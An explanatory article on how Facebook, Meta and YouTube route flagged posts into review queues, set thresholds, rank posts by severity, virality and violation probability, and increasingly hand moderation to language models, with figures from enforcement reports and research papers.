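# How Social Media Platforms Rank Posts for Human Review, and What This Teaches About Reviewing AI Outputs

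## How a flagged post reaches a human reviewer

Content moderation means finding the posts on an online platform that break its rules and deciding what to do about them. On the largest social media platforms, programs check posts as users upload them, and users report posts they object to. Together they flag far more material than the platform's reviewers can read. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation tool that Facebook built for its own review operation. According to the paper, such platforms receive billions of posts a day, and thousands of people review posts for Facebook.

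Platforms deal with this shortage by triage. The *review queue* is the list of flagged items waiting for a person. Under *chronological review*, people take items in the order they arrived. Under *ranked review*, a program computes a priority score for each item and people start with the highest scores. Organisations that ask scarce experts to check the outputs of AI systems face much the same shortage, so the platforms' experience is of interest outside social media.

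### From upload to decision

*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by researchers at Facebook, describes the usual path of a post. A *classifier*, a program that has learned from labelled examples to recognise violations, checks the post on upload and estimates its *violation probability*, the chance that it breaks the rules. If the estimate is very high, the system may delete the post at once, without human review. If the post is only suspicious, it goes to human reviewers. A post that passes this check can still reach them later if a user reports it or it becomes popular enough for the system to check it again. The later check helps, according to Halevy and colleagues, because comments from disbelieving readers are evidence, and because a hateful or misleading post does more harm in front of a large audience.

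While the post waits, the platform may demote it, or place it lower in users' feeds, so that fewer people see it. This limits the damage if the post is harmful, but the author loses readers even if it is harmless.

Many reports never reach a person. Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, says in its account of its review priorities, last updated in November 2024, that when its technology can analyse a reported post, the technology either acts on the report or leaves the post alone. *Automatic closure* means ending a report or an appeal without any person having looked at it. This may happen because the software judges that the post carries little risk, or because time runs out. Meta told the Oversight Board, the body it set up to rule on hard content cases, that a report closes automatically if nobody has reviewed the content within 48 hours, according to a Board decision summarised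 by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. Meta has also closed cases to keep its reviewers free for high-risk reports, a practice that Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* dates to early 2020, during the pandemic.

What is left becomes a job, which is Makhijani and colleagues' term for a reviewing task attached to one piece of content. Two users who flag the same post at different times can create two jobs, and a single report against a whole page may create a job for each of several posts on it. The system sorts jobs into queues by attributes such as language, region and suspected violation, and reviewers can take only the jobs they have the skills for. The reviewer then leaves the post up, takes it down or passes the job to someone else. The author of a removed post can appeal.

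A job's *turnaround time* is the time from when it enters the queue to the final decision, and it varies greatly with the amount of human work involved. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that some moderation labels on the social network Bluesky appeared within seconds of a post, while others took hours or days. The paper attributes the slow labels to people because of the delay, so it is better evidence that moderation happens at two speeds than that people did the slower work.

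### Errors, and how platforms count them

A moderation system can leave up a post that breaks the rules (a *missed violation*) or take down one that doesn't (a *wrongful removal*). How much a missed violation matters depends on its *severity*, meaning how much harm the post would do if it does break the rules, and its *virality*, meaning how fast it is spreading or how many more views a model predicts for it. A raw count of missed violations gives equal weight to a death threat that nobody will open and a mild insult that will reach a million readers.

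For this reason platforms prefer to count views. *Prevalence* is the share of all content views that fall on rule-breaking content, which platforms estimate from a sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%, or about 15 views in every 10,000. Facebook's explanation of the measure lists four ways users come to see a violation: the platform detects it only after people have seen it, people see it while it waits for review, the review decision is wrong, or nobody ever detects or reports it. Reviewing posts in a better order shortens the wait for those that matter most, but it doesn't help with posts that no one has flagged.

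Figures for wrongful removals are hard to compare because the denominator changes from one disclosure to the next. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. Meta's March 2026 report instead divides wrongful removals by all the content users produced in a quarter, which was hundreds of billions of pieces, and gives a rate of less than 0.1%. Since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million, that rate could still mean a great many mistakes. Meta did say that it halved its mistakes in the United States in early 2025, but the two percentages cannot establish a trend.

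### Why the order decides what nobody reads

*Reviewer capacity* is the number of reviews that people with the right language and skills can do in a given time. Suppose 1,000 items enter a queue each day and the reviewers can read 600. The backlog grows by 400 items a day, and after ten days it is 4,000, nearly a week's work.

If reviewers work strictly in order of arrival and the platform never drops an item, every item eventually gets reviewed, but each waits longer than the one before. An item that arrives on day 30 is reviewed on day 50, after most of the people who will ever see the post have seen it. If the platform instead closes unread items after 48 hours, the chronological queue reaches that limit within five days. From then on, reviewers read items that are almost two days old, and 400 a day expire unread, largely by accident of timing. Under ranked review, reviewers read the 600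 highest-scoring items each day, most of them soon after arrival, and the 400 lowest-scoring items expire.

So 400 items a day go unread whatever the order. When reviewers can keep up with arrivals, the order only affects how long each item waits, but in an overloaded queue it also determines which items no person will ever see. If 100 of the 1,000 items break the rules, an order unrelated to the rules leaves about 40 of them unread. A ranking that puts 90 of them in the top 600 leaves only ten unread, with the same staff and hours. But if the score consistently underrates some kind of post, ranked review may never show that kind to a person, whereas chronological review gives every kind some chance of being seen.

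The published evidence suggests that review queues are normally overloaded. Makhijani and colleagues note that standard queueing theory assumes items arrive at roughly the rate they can be processed, and that this is not true at Facebook. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the consequences on Twitter. They took tweets from a single day in September 2022, labelled by trained native speakers, ranked them by predicted hatefulness and early engagement, and simulated moderators working down from the top. With the numbers of moderators Twitter had reported, review prevented an average of only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech across six languages.

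Results varied widely around that average, depending on the language. English, French and German had meaningful reductions, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. German-speaking moderators with nothing to do cannot help with the Arabic queue. The simulation assumes a more laborious review process than platforms probably use, so real moderators may get further down the list than simulated ones. But that assumption would have to be very wrong to close the gap for Arabic, which needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a comparable result.

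### Two thresholds set what enters the queue

Platforms rank only the posts in the review queue, and they first choose two thresholds that determine which posts enter it. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) formalizes this choice using *p*, the probability that a post is a violation. The system automatically removes the post if *p* is at or above the upper threshold and automatically closes the case if *p* is below the lower one. Posts in between go to a human reviewer.

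If reviewers make no mistakes and the scores are well *calibrated*, the expected number of errors can be calculated from the scores. A classifier is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the items it scores at 0.7 break the rules. If *p* is an item's score, the expected number of wrongful removals is the sum of (1 − *p*) over all items above the upper threshold, and the expected number of missed violations is the sum of *p* over all items below the lower one. Suppose the system removes 1,000 posts with a score of 0.95 and closes the cases of 20,000 posts with a score of 0.02. About 50 of the removals and 400 of the closures would be mistakes, even though each closure is less likely to be wrong than each removal.

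In the earlier example, 1,000 items enter the queue each day and reviewers handle 600. The platform can eliminate the backlog by raising its lower threshold until only 600 items a day get in. Turnaround times then look excellent, but 400 items a day still go without human review, now because they are kept out of the queue. A short queue is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are seeing what they should, and any account of a platform's triage has to include the items that never enter it.

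The right starting point also depends on where an item came from. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) treats user-reported posts as probably harmful, so the software filters out clear violations and sends the rest to moderators. There are too many newly uploaded posts to do the same with them, so the threshold instead picks out posts that seem harmless enough to skip. Platforms don't follow this division strictly. In *How We Review Content* (2020), King and Gotimer announced that Facebook would use automation first for more kinds of violation, and said that reviewers would become less likely to see lower-severity reports about posts that few people were viewing or sharing. In 2025, Meta changed both thresholds, requiring more confidence before automatic removal and using large language models to take items out of review queues when the models were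 highly confident that nothing was wrong.

Setting a safe cutoff requires a better classifier than ranking does. Ranking works as long as worse posts get higher scores. A safe cutoff also requires the scores to be calibrated, meaning they match the true likelihood of a violation, and violations to separate cleanly from permitted posts. In the Twitter data, Tonneau and colleagues found no cutoff that caught most hate speech without also catching a large amount of permitted content, much of it merely rude. Yet about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, so classifiers of this quality are useful for choosing which posts to review, even though they are too unreliable to decide which posts break the rules. Ranking also requires calibration when a platform compares scores across queues, since a score of 0.7 should mean the same thing in Arabic as in German.

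If people see only the posts the software is unsure about, they can miss posts that it is confident about but people disagree on. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can even be more confident when people disagree more, so that satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language never look uncertain enough to be sent to a person. The study measured disagreement within one pool of raters, and other communities may disagree about other posts. Still, this is a problem for any two-threshold system, because these posts leave the process before ranking begins.

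Language models now also review many of the posts that fall between the thresholds. By 2026 they had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people at Meta, and the company planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta says that its models make 13% fewer errors than people do, but an employee told the newspaper that the models still remove harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast change. People still make high-impact decisions, such as final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). As models take over more of the routine work, it matters more which cases still go to a person.

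### Posts still online and posts already removed

Besides suspected violations that are still online, a review queue can hold posts that may have been removed by mistake. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), in a summary of industry practice, notes that a borderline post the classifier has already taken down may be sent for review, depending on its type, its views and whether its violation score falls below a set level.

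Posts that are still up and posts that have been removed need different priority scores. For a post that is still up, priority should rise with the probability that it breaks the rules (*p*), the harm it would do and the number of views it is still likely to get. Once a post is removed, any harm it was doing has stopped, but if the removal was a mistake, the author and audience have lost something the rules allow. Its priority should therefore rise with (1 − *p*) and with how much they lost. If removed posts were sorted by *p*, a post scoring 0.98 would be reviewed before one scoring 0.60, even though the second is 20 times as likely to deserve restoring (0.40 against 0.02).

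Muric and Minton show that if a platform counts both kinds of error as equally bad and wants only the most correct decisions, human review adds most where *p* is closest to 0.5, because the software is most likely to be wrong there. This rule is sensible for accuracy, but it doesn't account for severity or views. Under it, a reviewer would see a post with *p* near 0.5 that nobody will read before a probable threat that is spreading quickly.

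## Facebook's move from chronological to ranked review

At first, Facebook waited for users to report posts they objected to, and its reviewers then worked through the reports. In August 2020 King and Gotimer, two directors at the company, announced that software now chose the order of review. It ranked posts by their virality, their severity and the likelihood that they broke Facebook's rules.

The exact date of the change is unclear. King and Gotimer wrote as if the ranking was already running, and Kahn (2020), in *Facebook’s A.I. is getting better at finding malicious content*, reported only that Facebook had first let AI set the order of review that year. The date matters because Facebook sent its reviewers home in March 2020, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the new ranking from those of a sudden shortage of reviewers.

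### One pool for user reports and machine flags

Facebook gave more detail at a press briefing in November 2020. Until then, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, its models had taken down low-priority material by themselves, while high-priority posts that users reported went to people. The new system put every post that a user or a model flagged into a single pool. Software then filtered the pool, merged duplicates and ranked the rest.

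After the change, a user's report carried less weight. Under the old system, reviewers spent the vast majority of their time on reported posts, according to Meta, Facebook's parent company. In the combined pool, an unreported post with a higher score can move ahead of one that a user reported days earlier.

The single pool mixes reports with machine flags, but it is still divided by language and expertise. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, a page from January 2022, describes software that routes each post to reviewers with the right language and expertise and then ranks it. A post in Burmese is therefore ranked mainly against other posts in Burmese. If that queue is overloaded, a severe post in it may wait longer than a mild post in a language with reviewers to spare. At the time of the briefing, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers, many of them contractors, covering more than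 50 languages. That is an average of roughly 300 people per language, but Kahn noted that Facebook had far fewer moderators for less common languages.

Ryan Barnes, a Facebook product manager, told reporters that the company wanted to reach "the worst of the worst" and prioritize imminent real-world harm above everything else, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Barnes gave suicide, terrorism and child sexual abuse material as examples of severe harm, and spam, "which is not as urgent", as an example of minor harm.

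The other two factors came from the company's models. A post moved up the queue if it resembled posts that had already broken the rules. Facebook estimated virality with a model trained on older posts and the views they had collected. VentureBeat reported that the model also used current trends and the post's privacy settings, since a post that only the author's friends can see has a limited audience.

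King and Gotimer acknowledged that reviewers would become less likely to see lower-severity reports about posts that few people were viewing or sharing, and would spend more time on appeals and on training and checking the automated systems. At the briefing, Barnes said that all content violations "still receive some substantial human review". This is compatible with the August announcement if Barnes meant that people review some posts for every type of violation. It can't mean that a person reads every report, because automated systems handle some reports alone.

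### The weights, thresholds and closure rates stayed private

Facebook named the three factors in its ranking but never said how much each one counts. For example, one post might encourage self-harm and be likely to reach 50 people, while another is a mild insult likely to reach 500,000. Barnes's remark about imminent harm suggests that the self-harm post should be reviewed first. But Facebook also admitted that it would have given low priority to much of the material in a Wall Street Journal report on posts it had failed to remove, because that material had less potential to go viral. VentureBeat notes that the Journal had found depictions and praise of violence among the posts left up. So even fairly serious material could apparently rank lower if its audience was small, but outsiders can't tell how much lower without knowing the weights. Papers by the company's researchers describe several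 scoring formulas, but these don't reveal the settings in daily use.

Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, told Kahn that the system was meant to limit prevalence, but this stated goal doesn't settle the matter either. Prevalence counts views, and a view of a mild insult adds as much to the total as a view of a death threat. A queue designed only to reduce prevalence would therefore ignore severity. Facebook's queue took severity into account, so the company must have been pursuing some mix of fewer views of bad posts overall and fewer views of the worst ones.

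The definitions have also changed. Meta's page on review priorities, in its November 2024 version, defines virality as how quickly people are sharing a post, whereas in 2020 Facebook described a prediction of future views. These can differ a lot. For example, a post that a famous account uploaded a minute ago has hardly any shares but may soon have a million views. The same page describes severity as how *likely* a post is to lead to harm, although severity usually means how much harm. Taken literally, this would rank a post that is certain to cause slight offence above one with a small chance of getting somebody killed. This may just be loose wording on a page written for the public, but there is no technical document to check it against.

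Facebook and Meta also kept their thresholds private, and these statements don't give the share of reports that close without a person reading them, which is probably the number users would most like to know. "Less likely" to be reviewed could mean that people read nine in ten low-severity reports or one in a hundred.

Meta gave two reasons for the change on a November 2024 page. Under the old system, reviewers often spent "too much time on low-severity or clearly non-violating content" and too little on the posts with the greatest potential for harm. Many of their decisions also weren't useful for improving Meta's technology. Reviewers label each case with the policy that the post violated, and Meta trains its classifiers on those labels, but labels from easy cases do little to improve the classifiers.

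The two reasons don't always favour the same posts. An odd post with a tiny audience may do almost no harm, yet add more to the training data than an obvious, widely seen threat that needs urgent review. None of the three factors Meta describes covers how much a classifier would learn from a case, so it isn't clear how the company balances the two aims.

### What happened when reviewers went home

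The pandemic was close to a natural experiment, because platforms lost many of their reviewers within weeks for reasons unrelated to what users were posting. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020), who was Facebook's vice president for integrity, wrote that the company had sent its reviewers home in March and relied more on technology. It later brought many of them back online from home and a smaller number into offices. Rosen said Facebook would continue to use technology to put the potentially most harmful content first.

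The figures below show how many pieces of content the company acted on, usually by removing a post or covering it with a warning. They come from Rosen's August report, the data tables in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), and Rosen's summary of the following quarter's results, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). April to June was the first full quarter of the pandemic.

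| Content acted on | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | not in the summary |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,400 | 1.0 million |
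| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |

On Instagram, action against suicide and self-injury content fell by almost four-fifths in one quarter, and action against child exploitation content fell by about half. Rosen blamed the shortage of reviewers. Facebook relied heavily on people for both kinds of content, partly because reviewers' decisions helped improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies. This may have magnified the loss, because if nobody reviews an image that has 50 copies, the software may miss the copies too.

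In contrast, Facebook acted on more than twice as many hate speech posts as in the previous quarter. Rosen attributed the increase to better automatic detection in English and expanded automation in languages including Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. The share of this content that Facebook found before a user reported it rose from 89% to 95%. That percentage covers only hate speech that Facebook acted on, so it excludes posts that neither users nor software found. People often misread it as a share of all hate speech. Kahn, for instance, wrote in November that Facebook's systems could flag more than 94% of the hate speech on its sites.

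It is also hard to know how many of the 22.5 million decisions were right. Appeals would normally give some indication, but Facebook had so few reviewers that it couldn't always offer them. Users could still say they disagreed with a decision, and Rosen said the company reviewed many of these cases and restored posts where appropriate. Facebook also stopped calculating the prevalence of violent content and of adult nudity for the quarter because it prioritized removing harmful posts over measurement. The shortage weakened two of the main checks on the automated systems just as Facebook began to depend on them more.

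### YouTube chose to remove too much

YouTube faced the same shortage and explained its choice more fully. Its software normally flags videos for people to review, and they clear millions of them every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With far fewer reviewers, the company saw two options. It could remove only as much as the remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let the software remove more videos without human review, knowing some would be harmless.

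YouTube chose the second, in effect lowering its upper threshold. It removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, up from 5.6 million in the previous quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled. Some of the videos it removed in these areas were innocent dares and challenges that the software had classified as dangerous to children.

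YouTube kept its appeals process running and added staff to it, so there is some evidence on mistaken removals. Appeals rose from 166,000 in the first quarter to 325,000 in the second (Tubefilter, 2020), and YouTube said the share ending in reinstatement rose from 25% to 50%. The number of reinstated videos therefore roughly quadrupled, from about 41,500 to about 162,500.

Since removals doubled as well, creators appealed about the same proportion of them in both quarters, just under 3%. But they won more often, and reinstated videos rose from about 0.7% of removals to 1.4%. The true rate of wrongful removal is probably well above that, because over 97% of removals drew no appeal and some of those must have been mistakes too. The 50% success rate of appeals is also a poor estimate for all 11.4 million videos, since creators who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. Many removals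 affected almost nobody, as 42% of the removed videos had no views at all, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

To limit the damage to creators, YouTube did not issue strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. Strikes can eventually lead to a creator losing their channel, while a removed video can be restored fairly easily, so this is a sensible precaution for any organisation that has to let software act on uncertain cases.

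### The pandemic did not test the ranking

There is fairly good evidence from both companies that software could not replace reviewers at short notice without making enforcement worse, and that the kind of harm depended on what the software did with the cases people would have decided. Facebook and Instagram acted on fewer violations in the areas where they relied on people to find them, while YouTube removed more harmless videos when it let its software decide. The order of the queue has little to do with either result. Ranking can direct the remaining reviewers to the most urgent posts, but it doesn't increase the time they have for review.

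Even the effect of losing reviewers is difficult to measure precisely. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) pointed out that Facebook's action against suicide and self-injury content had already fallen from 5 million pieces in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020. Reviewers were at their desks for most of that first quarter, so something else probably caused much of the fall. The 5 million may also have been unusually high, since the figure for the previous quarter was only 2.5 million. During the shortage, action against child exploitation content rose on Facebook but not on Instagram, and Rosen did not explain the difference.

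The cause of the recovery is also unclear. By September, Instagram was again acting on as much suicide, self-injury and child exploitation content as before the pandemic, although Rosen said review capacity was still below normal. Returning reviewers may have gone to these areas first, as Facebook's stated priorities suggest, and better detection may have made up for some of the missing reviewers. Rosen's November report mentions both the priority for sensitive content and the improvements in AI but does not separate their effects.

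The 2020 figures don't show whether ranking helped. Facebook introduced the ranked queue at about the same time as it lost reviewers and expanded automation, and it reported no comparison group that stayed on chronological review. The figures also count every violation equally. Rosen said that Facebook still acted on the most harmful content within the affected categories. If so, the ranking may have worked well, and most of the missed posts may have been milder ones that few people saw. But Facebook published no breakdown by severity or views, so outsiders can't check this.

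Prevalence figures might have helped, but Facebook reported only that suicide and self-injury content received less than 0.05% of views. That share could have quadrupled from 0.01% to 0.04% without changing the statement. A proper test would randomly assign similar posts to a ranked or a chronological queue with the same number of reviewers, then compare how many people saw violations of each severity before reviewers made a decision. None of the 2020 reports contains such a test.

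### Meta reduces automatic enforcement in 2025

For several years after 2020, Meta generally moved towards more automatic detection, but in January 2025 it partly reversed course. According to its first-quarter report, it would still search automatically for illegal content and severe violations, but would rely more on users to report less severe ones before it acted. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, and sometimes required several layers of review before removing content.

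This change fits poorly with ranked review. Meta now often needs a user's report before it will consider a minor violation at all, but since 2020, reports about minor violations with small audiences have been among the least likely to reach a person. Software may still handle such a report, but if it can't, the report may wait until it closes. Meta may well consider this acceptable if it means fewer wrongful removals.

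Wrongful removals seem to have become less common, at least in the United States. Mistakes there had fallen by about half in early 2025, and by more than 75% by the time of Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The global improvement looks smaller. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a measure called enforcement precision, the percentage of removals that are correct, and reported it as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026 it was around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures are better than Meta's estimate for December 2024, which corresponds to precision of 80% to 90%, but roughly one removal in twelve is still wrong. The comparison is only approximate, because Meta doesn't say in its summaries whether the newer figures leave out large spam attacks,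 as the December estimate did.

Another weakness of precision as a measure of progress is that a platform can raise it by removing only the most obvious violations. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta took action on less content in a range of policy areas and found a smaller share of that content before users reported it. Judging whether Meta was now missing more violations requires looking at prevalence, which changed the most for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

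| Quarter | Share of views on violent and graphic content, Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | higher, no figure in the summary | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affect how samples are labelled |
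| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

By mid-2026 the figure was about three times what it had been before the change. The January 2025 policy can't be blamed for all of that increase, because wars and attacks produce violent footage whatever a platform's rules are, and prevalence can rise when reviewers label samples differently, even if users see nothing new. But Meta attributed the increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to make fewer mistakes, a rare public admission that reducing wrongful removals can mean missing more violations. It said it had since taken measures to counter the increase.

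The apparent size of the trade-off also depends on how the figures are presented. Meta described prevalence in early 2025 as largely unchanged for most problem areas, while Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* emphasised the exceptions. Both descriptions fit the data. Violent content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09%, which is only two or three more views in every 10,000 but a relative increase of roughly 30% to 50%. Bullying and harassment rose less, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%.

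The later reports also show a risk of automation. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called a very brief period. Meta didn't say how long the bug lasted or how many posts it affected. A software fault can do more damage than one reviewer misunderstanding a rule, because it can affect every post the software checks until someone notices, rather than only the posts that reviewer sees.

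### AI systems take over reviewers' work

Meta now expects software to do much of the reviewing. In its report on the third quarter of 2025, it said that more advanced language models would reduce the need for human review in areas that are easy to automate, leaving people to focus on the most sensitive and difficult cases. In a March announcement, *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta’s Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) said it would rely less on the outside companies that supply reviewers over the next few years, and would deploy each new system once it consistently performed better than existing methods. It said software was suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content, drug sales and scams, while people would continue to decide matters such as reports to law enforcement.

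In its announcement, Meta reports that AI systems in one test caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation content as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The systems also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Some of the gain seems to come from combining clues. Meta describes an account that someone logged into from a new location before changing the password and editing the profile. Each step might look harmless to a reviewer, but together they suggested that the account was stolen.

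Meta's claim about language coverage may be the most important one for overloaded queues. Meta says that it previously covered about 80 languages, that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, and that it can add capacity in any of these languages as needed. If the systems are accurate, a severe post in a language with few human reviewers would no longer have to wait for one. But the announcement gives no error rates for individual languages.

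Some Meta employees doubt that the systems are ready. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they told the Guardian in November 2026 that the tools often missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down legitimate posts. Some teams had lost half their staff, and employees said affected users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta rejected allegations of political bias and cited its latest tests, in which the systems found 10% more violations than people did and made fewer mistakes on average.

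Both accounts could be accurate. An average over all content can improve while results get worse for a particular language or for political speech, and Meta's statement doesn't break the average down. There is little outside evidence. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reported that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The count may have risen because Meta removed more accounts or because more people had heard of the group and reported their cases to it. It also doesn't show how many of the takedowns were mistakes.

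The evidence is firmer that Meta has fewer outside reviewers. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that one contractor in Barcelona laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. That equals about one in seven of the reviewers Facebook had in 2020, though the total may have changed since. A Spanish union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, calling them retaliation against workers who exercised their rights.

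Unlike the pandemic shortage, which was temporary and unplanned, this reduction is deliberate and comes with much better software. Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. This is the best evidence so far that the new systems reduce how much prohibited content users see. But Meta said in March that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. If the enforcement models and the measurement tools misclassify the same kinds of post, those posts will stay up and be missing from the figures. Human checks on a random sample of posts would reveal the problem, if Meta keeps enough people to do them.

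Meta's public explanation of how it ranks posts for human review dates from November 2024, before it cut back automatic enforcement and before language models took over much of the queue. It is therefore unclear whether severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation still determine which of the remaining cases people review first.

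## How Meta's researchers score and schedule posts

Meta has named the factors in its ranking but not their weights. Papers by its researchers give formulas for some of the scores, though they omit many of the numbers needed to rank a real post. The formulas address how much reviewing a post is worth and which post to review next when each post's audience may grow or disappear while it waits.

### Review value and integrity value

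Makhijani and colleagues, who built the QUEST simulator at Facebook, use a score called *review value*. It measures how many bad experiences a review would prevent relative to the time and effort it takes. A simple version depends on predicted views, severity and review time. They give no exact formula, but dividing expected harm by review time fits their description.

This division can change the order a great deal, because a review at Facebook may take anything from a few seconds to many minutes. Suppose that reviewing a long video would prevent 6,000 units of harm and take ten minutes, while reviewing a text post would prevent 600 units and take 20 seconds. Reviewing the video prevents 10 units of harm per second, and reviewing the text post prevents 30. In ten minutes a reviewer could review 30 such text posts and prevent 18,000 units of harm, three times as much as by reviewing the video.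 But long videos then wait longer than their harm alone would justify, and someone trying to avoid review could exploit this.

Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe a ranking system that Meta put into use. Their measure of a post's importance is its *integrity value*:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Meta assigns a severity score to each type of violation, and zero to a post that breaks no rule. Nobody knows a post's true severity until a person reviews it, so the system estimates its expected severity. The formula has no separate term for violation probability because expected severity already includes it. For example, a post with a 50% chance of being a violation of severity 10, and otherwise harmless, has an expected severity of 5.

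Without the constant, a post that nobody is likely to see would have a value of zero however bad it was. The constant in effect gives every post the same number of extra views. For example, one post might have an expected severity of 10 and 300 predicted views, and another an expected severity of 1 and 10,000 predicted views. With no constant, they score 3,000 and 10,000, so the milder post comes first. With a constant of 1,000, they score 13,000 and 11,000, so the more severe post comes first. The order changes when the constant passes about 780.

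For a post that a million people will see, adding a constant of 1,000 would make almost no difference, so the constant mainly helps severe posts with small audiences. If the constant were very large, the ranking would depend almost entirely on severity. According to Avadhanula and colleagues, Meta tunes it to give severe violations enough priority even when they aren't spreading. The researchers don't publish its value, so it is hard to know how much protection it provides.

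### Forecasting a post's audience

Both scores depend on a forecast of views, which Meta makes with a *Hawkes process*, a statistical model of events that set off further events, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. On a social network, someone who sees a post may share it, and the share brings new viewers. In the model, each view raises the expected rate of further views by an amount that fades over time. If each view leads directly to an average of 0.8 more, one view eventually leads to an average of five, including itself. As the average number of direct further views approaches one, the total grows without limit.

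In the simplest version of the model, the expected rate of new views falls exponentially. If a post now gets *r* views an hour and that rate declines at a speed *a*, the expected number of future views is *r*/*a* in total and (*r*/*a*) × (1 − e^(−*at*)) over the next *t* hours. Two posts that are equally popular now can therefore have very different expected totals. If both get 1,000 views an hour, the expected number of future views is 2,000 for a post with an *a* of 0.5 and 20,000 for one with an *a* of 0.05.

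Facebook's popularity model estimates such a growth parameter from a post's features and early views. It also predicts how many views the post will have gained by one or more fixed times, and combines the two to forecast views at any other time. For example, if *a* is 0.1, a forecast of 8,000 views over the next 24 hours implies about 4,000 in the next six. The same model can therefore estimate how many people will see a post before a reviewer is free and how many a review would still protect.

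Facebook's researchers tested the model on two months of posts from public pages, and its accuracy compared well with that of separate models trained for each time span. Public pages probably have larger audiences than most private users, so the test is less informative about posts with very few viewers. A forecast that is too low could leave such a post unreviewed.

Forecasts also have to change as a post spreads. Avadhanula and colleagues report that Meta's system updates them using the view histories of similar posts by similar users. Makhijani and colleagues recommend making the forecast at the time of review. A post that was expected to get few views when it entered the queue can then move up if a popular account shares it.

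### Combining many classifiers into one score

Meta uses many models to estimate risk, from trained classifiers to simple rules that look for particular phrases. At first, it gave each type of violation its own risk score and a fixed amount of reviewer time, which made it hard to respond when one type suddenly became more common. It then moved to a single model, Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE), which covered text, images and all types of violation. WPIE was more accurate overall, but it was less precise than a specialised model for some violations and adapted too slowly to new ones.

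The system Avadhanula and colleagues describe went back to the specialised models but first made their scores comparable, because a 0.8 from a nudity model and a 0.6 from a threat model may mean quite different things. It sorts each model's scores into bins and learns a multiplier for each bin from reviewers' decisions on earlier posts. If *x* is a model's score for a post and *y* is the severity a reviewer found, the multiplier is the sum of *xy* divided by the sum of *x*², the usual least-squares estimate.

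Suppose reviewers found an average severity of 2 among posts that scored 0.8 on the nudity model, and 4.5 among posts that scored 0.6 on the threat model. The multipliers are then 2.5 and 7.5. A new post with both scores gets rescaled scores of 2.0 and 4.5, and the system keeps the higher one. This is a slightly broader sense of calibration than before, because the rescaled scores are meant to match the average severity that reviewers find, not just the share of posts that break the rules.

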